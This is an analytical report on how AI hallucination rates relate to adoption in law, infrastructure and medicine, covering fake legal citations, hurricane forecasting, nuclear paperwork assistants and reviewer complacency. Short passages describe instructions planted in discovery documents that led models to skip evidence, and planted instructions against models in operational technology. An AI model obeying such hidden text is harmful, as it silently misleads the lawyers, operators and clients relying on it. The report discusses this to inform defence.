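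Newer models did much better on Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai statutes and invented none of them. Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. The small model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of the sections it cited.

One result covers Thai statutes and the other covers US court cases, so the difference between them does not measure a year's progress. But factual reliability clearly depends on the task, since Fable 5.1 often guessed wrongly on AA-Omniscience.

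### How cases can rise while models improve

Charlotin's tracker lists court decisions that discuss a party's use of AI-generated falsehoods. Its worldwide total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

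In early June 2026 the tracker held 1,545 cases worldwide, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and UNC Law Library counted 1,058 from the United States. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

The number of reported cases depends on how many filings people write with AI, what share of those contain an error that nobody removes, and what share of the errors a court notices and describes. If use grows tenfold and the error rate halves, bad filings grow fivefold. If courts also become twice as likely to notice an error, reported cases grow tenfold, even though the models have improved.

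Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, which are harder to check. Even at GPT-4o's rate of 1.23% fake citations, going from 10 citations to 20 would raise a brief's chance of containing a fake from about 12% to 22%, if the errors are independent.

The US figures for lawyers suggest that adoption alone cannot explain the rise. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 14 cases involving US lawyers in 2024 and 207 in 2025, nearly 15 times as many. If 30% of firms used AI in 2024, that share could have risen to at most 100%, a little more than triple. Heavier use within each firm, worse checking or more vigilant courts must account for the remaining factor of at least four.

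eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection was the reason, because people looking harder should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument applies to Charlotin's searching but not to the courts' own vigilance. If a judge failed to notice a fake citation in 2023, there is no decision for anyone to find now.

Even the larger totals are small compared with the number of cases courts handle. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counted about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million filed in the United States since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Most of those 40 million probably involved little legal argument, and UNC Law Library notes that the record covers only people whom a court caught and wrote about. Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were that many cases, all things considered.

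### Are the numbers now falling?

Robert reports that the tracker's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If he is right, the decline is the first clear sign in court records that factual reliability has improved in everyday use.

The fall may be partly an illusion, because Charlotin keeps adding older decisions. Subtracting the four quarterly counts leaves about 940 cases from before 2026, but the tracker held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Most of the difference must be decisions he found later. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grows by 25%, it will reach 470 and exceed the first quarter's.

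Less thorough searching could also lower the count. Charlotin said keeping up the database was "really starting to feel a bit too much", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

The errors may be changing as well. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as observing that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. These are harder to notice than a nonexistent case.

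### Real cases, wrong law

A citation to a real case can still give the wrong page, misquote the judge or attribute to the court a claim it never made. Lawyers call a reference to an exact page a pincite, and a wrong one can mean a long search for the reader.

AI can help check briefs for errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them using search tools. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of wrong page references (pincites), partly because free databases often lack official page numbers.

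The model also raised many false alarms. It found 84.4% of all the planted errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct. A few of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the original lawyers, but a clerk using this tool would still spend much of the day checking citations that had nothing wrong with them.

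The law also changes. In a Thai case from 2014, a woman claimed a social security payment after her sister died without a spouse, children or parents. The court refused because the statute did not list siblings as heirs. Parliament added them in 2015, so a model that applied today's text of the correct section to her case would wrongly award her the money.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 67% of the Thai Supreme Court decisions they examined cite law that has since changed. On average, this lowered 13 models' scores only slightly, by 0.25 points out of 10 when they read the current version of an amended section and by 0.79 when they missed a repealed law.

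A larger problem is applying the law to the facts. When the researchers supplied the exact sections the court had relied on, the commercial models still reached the court's verdict in only 72% to 92% of answers. More reliable citations would not have helped, because the models already had the right law.

Other faults appear only in complete pieces of work. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, the legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A judge would have no reason to object to either. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, which tests whether agents can complete legal work with documents and spreadsheets, the best agent passed 27% of tasks in November 2026. Errors may therefore still be limiting the use of AI for whole assignments, though they did not limit its use for research and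 drafting.

### When accuracy stays the same and safety changes

The lease-interpretation tests by Liang and colleagues show how separate these faults can be. By their definition, a good answer to a tenant's question must apply the right law and give evidence that supports its claims, and the system must have been right to answer at all. If a tenant leaves out a decisive fact, such as the type of tenancy, the system should ask for it.

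Liang and colleagues counted a response as trustworthy only if it met every requirement for its question and contained no serious failure. Two legal experts graded the responses to 300 questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as the researchers added safeguards.

| Safeguard added | Accuracy | Claims with full support | Right choice to answer, ask, abstain or refer | Serious failures | Trustworthy responses |
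|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 70.2% | 68.3% | 20.7% | 58.7% |
| Check that the law applies to this tenancy | 83.0% | 77.8% | 68.7% | 15.7% | 65.7% |
| Build the answer from selected evidence | 83.7% | 84.5% | 69.0% | 11.7% | 72.0% |
| Check each statement against its source | 83.7% | 91.2% | 69.0% | 8.0% | 78.0% |
| Decide explicitly whether to answer | 84.0% | 92.0% | 88.7% | 5.7% | 82.3% |

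The first three safeguards greatly improved the evidence but barely changed the system's judgement about when to answer, and the last one did the reverse. Overall, serious failures fell by almost three-quarters, while accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. A law firm comparing the first and last versions on accuracy alone would have seen almost no reason to pay for the safer one.

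The share of trustworthy responses is probably too high. A trustworthy response is supposed to require the right choice about answering, but in the fourth version more responses were rated trustworthy than met that requirement. The graders apparently accepted some responses of a different kind from the one they expected. The model is also small and old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current products. But the safeguards were in the software around the model, and a firm could add similar ones to a better model.

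### Clients, secrets and hostile documents

An AI legal assistant also faces pressure from clients. A brief can honestly argue one side, since that is an advocate's job, but private advice has to be candid about a weak case. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models would correct a user's confident false statements about health, finance and law. The best model corrected 94.7% on average, excluding meaningless responses. A client who keeps insisting would be a harder test than a single confident statement.

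In Harvey's tests, the model had the opposite fault. It made needless concessions and gave too little weight to the client's interests, so training it only to resist clients could make its briefs worse.

Confidentiality depends on who holds the information and what the law protects. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *US v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with chatbots, because chatbots are not lawyers. AI Productivity describes how the defendant, charged over a $300 million securities fraud, had used them to test his legal theories. The ruling concerned a client acting for himself, so it does not settle how courts will treat a lawyer's own use. A better chatbot could increase the danger, since a client who gets useful answers has more reason to confide in it.

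Legal AI is also vulnerable to instructions hidden in the documents it reviews. In a lawsuit, each side hands over files that the other side's AI may read, so each has a motive and an opportunity to plant such instructions. Even GPT-6 Astra sometimes obeyed planted instructions in Gray Swan's tests. If hidden text led a model to skip an incriminating email, the error would not appear in Charlotin's tracker because it would not produce a false citation in a brief.

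### What sanctions can enforce

US court rules guard against invented citations by making the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, whatever tool produced the text. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court went further and required filings to include a verification that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Some judges also expect lawyers to check the other side's citations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

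These duties limit AI to assisting lawyers in most legal work, however accurate the models become. The duties also make partial accuracy a poor excuse. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, in which the court imposed a $5,000 sanction even though a lawyer pointed out that 90% of the citations were accurate.

Penalties are usually modest and unpredictable. Of the 587 cases involving US lawyers that Vaquill counted by October 2026, 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 to a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Bloomberg Law reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing lawyers who discovered their fake citations. Such awards give opponents a reason to look for fake citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes another case, in which the Seventh Circuit,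 a federal appeals court, only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions.

How a lawyer responds after an AI error is found in a filing often affects the penalty. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error set the starting point for the penalty, while delay, concealment and blaming others often made the consequences worse. This pattern encourages lawyers to correct the record but does less to make them check before filing.

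Firms' own rules have failed too. AI Briefing, a legal newsletter, reports that the large New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell had AI policies, compulsory training and supervisory review, but followed none of them for an emergency motion containing fabricated citations. The opposing firm found the errors. In another case, the lawyer at fault chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that when he was told his quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place.

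Sanctions probably do not explain much of the apparent fall in cases during 2026. Lawyers have more to fear from sanctions than people who represent themselves do, so if sanctions were the main cause, lawyers' share of cases should have dropped. But their share of US cases was about 40% in early June and 39% in October, which implies that it was about the same among the cases added in between. Better models would reduce errors in both groups, as Charlotin suggests.

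The safeguard is weakest for people without lawyers, who account for 59% of the US cases. They have no licence to lose, and New York judges have not imposed large fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Their use is also assisted, but many of them don't know that AI can invent cases and can't afford the databases they would need to check. Liu and colleagues propose in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that courts explain the risk in their guides, screen filings automatically and give the public free access to the official text of decisions. Canada already has a free national database of court decisions, so its judges can more fairly expect anyone to check that a case exists.

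## Did better accuracy open infrastructure and public systems to AI?

In hospitals and law firms, AI mostly produces text that people can read before acting on it. Infrastructure also depends on equipment that acts automatically, such as controllers that open valves, balance electrical loads and shut down reactors. AI can control this equipment directly or advise the people who run it, for example by forecasting a storm, predicting when a pump will fail or finding a passage in a manual.

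A language model's factual reliability matters a great deal for advice, especially for document search, but far less for control, where a small program may read a pressure gauge and adjust a valve without producing any statements.

### Which AI advises and which controls

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts uses of AI by how close they come to the equipment.

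| Where the AI works | Usual kind of AI | Typical job |
|---|---|---|
| Local controllers | Small predictive models, trained in advance | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping equipment in a safe state |
| Control room for one process | Predictive models | Warning operators about early signs of a fault |
| Control systems for a whole site | Predictive models | Forecasting maintenance, recommending actions |
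| Business networks | Language models and agents, among others | Improving workflows, analysing exported data |

Only the first row involves direct control, and language models typically appear only in the last. The agencies list established and potential uses together, so the table does not show how many power companies or water utilities had adopted these uses. The agencies also note that machine learning and statistical models have been part of infrastructure engineering for many years, so AI entered this sector long before language models became accurate.

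### Hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasting is the clearest case of accuracy leading to adoption. Traditional physics-based models start from current atmospheric conditions and use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. AI weather models, which are not language models, start from the same conditions but apply relationships learned from past weather. Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to its *WeatherNext* (2026).

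Storm forecasters can measure accuracy unusually well because they can compare a forecast with the actual storm within days. The US National Hurricane Center calculates a forecast's skill as 100 × (b − f)/b, where f is the forecast's error and b is the error of a simple baseline that ignores the current state of the atmosphere. If the baseline misses the storm's position by 200 nautical miles and the forecast misses by 60, the skill is 70%.

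AI weather models have existed since about 2022, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The National Hurricane Center began using them in its operations in late June 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the Center and its partners tested the tools thoroughly before letting them influence any operational decision.

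The results justified the decision. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the average of DeepMind's forecasts with the Center's official ones for 2025. DeepMind's were slightly better at predicting the paths of Atlantic storms up to three days ahead, and better at two to five days in the eastern Pacific. In 2026 the Center added the model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models into one forecast. One of these aids, HCCA, weights models by their past performance, so a model that becomes more accurate gains influence almost automatically.

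In August 2026 DeepMind reported that, for cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It equated this improvement with about a decade of ordinary progress. In the 2026 season, through 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts and all other publicly available models, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

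John Cangialosi, Jonathan Martinez and James Franklin, the former Center official who shared the 2026 figures, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper. The evidence is therefore less independent than it looks, although anyone can compare a forecast with where the storm went. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check from the French research institute Inria and the insurer AXA. It found that a DeepMind model scored better on location than Europe's leading physics-based system for 90% of the 2025 storms evaluated, but had weaknesses in its predictions of storm strength and in how widely its scenarios spread.

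The model was attractive for its speed as well as its accuracy. DeepMind's software produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so it can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm, up from 50 in 2025. Forecasters would learn less about unlikely disasters from a slower model of equal accuracy. Timeliness could also be an obstacle regardless of accuracy, since some AI models' forecasts did not arrive reliably enough for routine use in 2025.

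### Why the forecaster still decides

A human specialist at the Center writes the official forecast. Dan Brown, who heads the Center's operations, gives one reason in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026): individual models can "wildly flip their tracks or intensity projections from cycle to cycle". A town cannot repeatedly order and cancel an evacuation in one day, so forecasters value stability as well as accuracy. The specialist also looks at live aircraft and satellite data on the storm's structure.

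Human judgement may help most during rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum winds rise by at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) in 24 hours. Between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts predicted more of these episodes than the models that Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with. Most of that period came before the Center used the new AI models, so the result does not show that people outperform DeepMind's model at this task. The official forecasts of 2025 also drew on DeepMind's output, which makes it hard to compare human and machine performance.

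Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, shows how the two can work together. Four days before landfall, the Center's forecast of the storm's path was off by 11 nautical miles, according to NOAA, the Center's parent agency. Over the whole storm, DeepMind's forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better. Hogsett praises the AI models' performance on Melissa but warns against judging a tool by one storm, since the traditional models did better on others.

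The three other safety properties matter less here than in a hospital. Honesty under pressure hardly arises, because nobody can argue with a weather model, claim authority over it or give it a reason to mislead. The model takes no actions that would need stopping, and a forecaster who distrusts its output can ignore it. Robustness still matters, because a model trained on past storms may forecast an unusual one badly. But physics-based models make different kinds of errors, so forecasters can treat a disagreement between the two as a warning. To manipulate a forecast, an attacker would also have to corrupt weather observations, which is much harder than hiding a sentence in a document.

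### Language models in nuclear plants

US nuclear plants adopted language models quickly in 2026. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that suppliers had offered AI to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors and that most had accepted. The main products are Atomic Canyon's assistant, NIVA, and a set of tools from its competitor Nuclearn. According to the report, both companies' language models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

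AI assistants at US nuclear plants mainly handle paperwork. Plants must document how they respond to every potential problem, even a crack in the pavement. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that NIVA has one assistant that answers questions from regulations, industry standards and technical reports, and another for operating experience. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* describes how Diablo Canyon in California became the first US nuclear plant to use generative AI through an earlier collaboration with Atomic Canyon.

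Accuracy probably helped AI gain adoption in the nuclear industry. Three industry organisations chose Atomic Canyon through a competition and worked with it to develop and validate an AI assistant, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). They would probably not have endorsed a tool that invented regulations. But Jerrold Vincent, a co-founder of Nuclearn, attributes the rapid adoption to technology companies' demand for nuclear power for their data centres and to the plants' ageing equipment, shrinking workforce and enormous amount of paperwork. Those pressures would have made even a moderately accurate search tool attractive.

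An AI assistant that doesn't control any equipment can still contribute to an accident. A maintenance engineer might act on a wrong figure from a manual, or repeat an old mistake because the search missed the one relevant incident. Language models are much better at short summaries than at long technical documents, so even the best of them could miss such an incident. How serious this risk is depends on whether the engineer opens the original document before starting work.

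The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses AI. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, credits the technology with shortening reviews of licence applications (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The AI's role is again advisory, but an omission in a safety review could affect a reactor for decades.

AI control of nuclear reactors remains at the research stage. According to Larson's *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (2026), Microsoft has committed $60 million to a partnership with the US Department of Energy that includes automating reactor control at national laboratories. Regulators and other experts have also practised assessing AI that monitors a plant in real time, using an invented use case and a mock safety submission, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project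 gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

### What nuclear regulators ask

In October 2024 the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It judged them generally sufficient for AI but found some areas where operators may need clearer guidance. Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece, criticises the commission for having no rules specific to AI and contrasts the United States with other nuclear powers.

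Rules that don't mention language models can still exclude them. For example, engineers require a reactor's protection system to respond the same way every time conditions call for a shutdown, and a model that sometimes gives different answers to the same input would fail that requirement. Some guides also imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain radiation-safety tasks, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so a chatbot might not qualify even if it were accurate about every relevant regulation.

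Fierce Network's objection is stronger when AI gives advice. A rule about shutdown systems does not specify how often a document assistant may be wrong or how carefully an engineer must check its output.

### Power and water

CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. One reason they give is hallucination, since a false reading or explanation could lead an operator to damage equipment or create unsafe conditions.

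This is the best evidence in the sector that factual error holds language models back, but the same agencies list many obstacles that a more truthful model would not remove. Attackers can manipulate models through planted instructions. A model can become less accurate as a plant changes its processes, and operators may not be able to tell why it made a decision. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, and a model may respond too slowly to control a fast process. The agencies also worry that staff will lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

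Their advice therefore focuses on the system around the model. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving it standing access to the equipment. With this design, an attacker who took over the model could still mislead an operator but could not use the model to open a valve.

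Even a useful predictive model can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a power company monitors 1,000 machines, ten of which will fail next month. A model that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy machines will raise about 59 alarms, 50 of them false. Staff who keep inspecting healthy machines may start to ignore the alarms. A language model's score on factual questions would not help the company predict this accuracy problem.

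Some AI may arrive inside equipment that a utility buys for other reasons. The agencies report that suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict changes in a power grid's frequency. They urge utilities to demand details of these features and the ability to switch them off. As with hospital records software, a utility can adopt AI this way without anyone there being convinced that it is accurate.

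The guidance is voluntary. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed it on to water utilities the next day and warned that attackers increasingly target operational technology. This threat makes robustness more urgent for a water utility than another small reduction in hallucinations.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has the most demanding standard. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect any failure that could cause a catastrophe to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show that a system is this safe, because ruling out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

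Engineers instead combine parts that fail independently and analyse how each can fail. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But two copies of a language model that receive the same misleading input are likely to make the same mistake, so a second copy would add much less protection. Models from different developers might do better, but they learn from much of the same text.

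Lower thresholds are also hard to meet. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues estimate that autonomous use in critical infrastructure will probably require success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. In March 2026 they thought no agent came close. An agent that made one decision a minute would fail about every 17 hours at 99.9% and every 69 days at 99.999%. At 97%, roughly the best models' single-try score on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, it would fail about every half hour.

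Some newer results look closer to the threshold. For example, GPT-6 Astra drew no serious flag in 99.94% of replayed coding tasks, though avoiding serious misconduct is easier than doing the whole job correctly. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the last fractions of a percentage point are much harder to gain than the first, which makes it risky to assume that recent progress will continue at the same rate.

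Industrial safety standards base the acceptable failure rate on the consequences of failure, so a tool that schedules inspections does not have to be as reliable as one that shuts down a reactor. In air traffic control, a tool meant only to advise could come close to controlling aircraft. If a language model drafted instructions to pilots, a controller would formally approve each one, but might have only seconds to check it when several aircraft were converging. For onboard software, the aviation standard DO-178C requires deterministic behaviour, meaning the same output every time under the same conditions, which a lower hallucination rate does not provide.

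### Faithful to false inputs

A system can reproduce its information perfectly and still be wrong if that information is false. This may have happened in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

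The cause is still in dispute. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

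If outdated intelligence was the cause, a lower hallucination rate would not have prevented the deaths. Suppose a database still lists a building as a barracks years after a school moved in. If a model calls it a barracks, a test of faithful summarising would mark the answer correct. Resistance to hostile instructions would not help either, since nobody planted the error.

The remedy is a second, independent source of information. CISA and its partners recommend that plant staff check AI output against other sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Hurricane forecasters have measurements from aircraft in the storm. Checking a target takes a recent photograph and time, and 1,000 targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many analysts can work in parallel and planners may prepare lists in advance, so this rate alone does not show that anyone skipped a check.

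### Does infrastructure support the hypothesis?

Hurricane forecasting supports the idea that accuracy can drive adoption, but not that adoption came too early. The missing safety properties matter little when the model only advises and people can compare its forecasts with the storm every few hours. The case also involves specialised weather models, whose progress had little to do with the fall in language models' hallucinations.

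Nuclear plants are a better test because they adopted language models in the same year that the models became much more reliable. Their use of the models expanded for document search under human review. But greater factual reliability did not lead US plants to use language models to control reactors, so the third link in the argument fails for the most dangerous use.

On balance, developments in this sector up to late 2026 count against the hypothesis, but they offer less reassurance about the future. CISA's advice on language models is based partly on hallucination, and suppliers can now cite much better figures on hallucination. Because the advice is voluntary, a utility could treat that improvement as sufficient and overlook CISA's other objections. The hypothesis would gain real support if an operator let a language model change the settings of live equipment and cited the model's factual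 accuracy as the reason.

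## Do people check a more accurate model less?

Most of the uses described so far rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. A doctor signs the note, a lawyer signs the brief and a specialist writes the official hurricane forecast. That person is often also the main safeguard against faults that accuracy tests don't measure, such as a model following an instruction hidden in a patient's record. If people check less carefully as a model makes fewer mistakes, better factual reliability could weaken that safeguard.

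Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for checking a system's output less carefully because it is usually right. They studied it in pilots and plant operators long before language models existed.

### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial control rooms where computers did most of the work and operators were left to notice failures and take over. Bainbridge argued that even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also lose skills they seldom use, so they are out of practice when an emergency comes. The most successful systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators intervene least often.

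*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed later experiments and found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in an emergency department. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

People are more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A doctor checking a summary has to compare it with a record rather than search an image, so the size of the effect may be different.

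There is much less evidence that language models erode professional skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes concerns in viewpoint and survey papers that learners may accept convenient, fluent answers too early. Most doctors who review AI output today trained without it, so any loss of skill may appear first among their successors. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students, who had yet to develop that skill. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

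### What doctors miss

The most realistic test, reported in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), took place in a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model. The analysis included 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

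The two kinds of error were equally common, so rarity cannot explain that difference. More likely, an unsupported statement stands out to someone who has just seen the child, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation reads like ordinary medical prose. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and either looks normal on the page. The clinicians were clearly reading the drafts, so the number of edits was a poor guide to what they had missed.

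Twenty of the 44 errors remained after review, about one for every three AI-drafted documents. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. That is reassuring about typical cases, but finding no serious errors in 58 documents is compatible with a true serious-error rate of about 5%.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that measured the effect of wrong advice on doctors' diagnoses. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and judging their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

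Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

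The trial shows that wrong AI advice could still mislead physicians who had 20 hours of training, even when they were free to ignore it. It does not show that the training was useless, since everyone had received it, or that these physicians would have done better without AI advice, since the comparison group also had it.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes closer to testing complacency because it first gave people a reason to trust the system. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

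| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies have also found low detection rates. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports published rates for human reviewers, including a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

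One randomised trial, however, suggests that doctors do not simply copy what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that, in real consultations, researchers who tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessment did barely better than chance. This result does not show whether the doctors would have noticed a mistake.

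Human editing can also make a good draft slightly worse. JUCM describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand and also edited AI drafts. The edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones on completeness, correctness, conciseness and usefulness. But the unedited drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.23 for the edited versions.

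### Does the error rate itself matter?

None of these trials compared people reviewing a more accurate model with people reviewing a less accurate one. They show that people miss errors, but not that people miss a larger share of them as a model improves. The survey about Epic's record summaries also showed that some people are comfortable checking lightly when a tool is not very accurate.

There are practical reasons to expect checking to fall, even among careful people. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a worker should check a draft, treating the check as a search for a single error. Suppose that:

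- a share q of drafts contain an error;
- finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average;
- repairing it takes R minutes;
- missing it costs c minutes of somebody's time later.

If the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before. The worker should stop when the share of drafts with an undetected error falls to q† = κ/(c − R). If q is that share before checking, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), or zero if q is below q†.

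In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes ten hours, which makes q† about 0.85%. When 10% of drafts contain errors, the worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes and will find 92% of the errors. When 2% do, the worker should check for about four minutes and will find 58%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. The model with the lower error rate saves eight minutes of checking per draft, but the finished work is no more accurate.

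If ordinary errors are the only danger, this worker is right to check a better model less. A complacent worker, by contrast, thinks the model is more reliable than it is and checks even less. In Lijo's formula, someone who thinks the error rate is half what it really is lets through twice as many errors, as long as they still do some checking.

Lijo tested part of this theory by varying the error rate, but the reviewers were AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs against company filings and could look up as many as nine figures. Its instructions were to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. When it knew the true error rate, it usually checked nothing at 2% and always checked everything at 10% or more.

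In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told some reviewers that the rate was 3%. These reviewers made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the 40. Reviewers who knew the true rate let none through. The misinformed reviewers missed errors because they didn't look up the relevant lines. A reviewer corrected the error in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed one.

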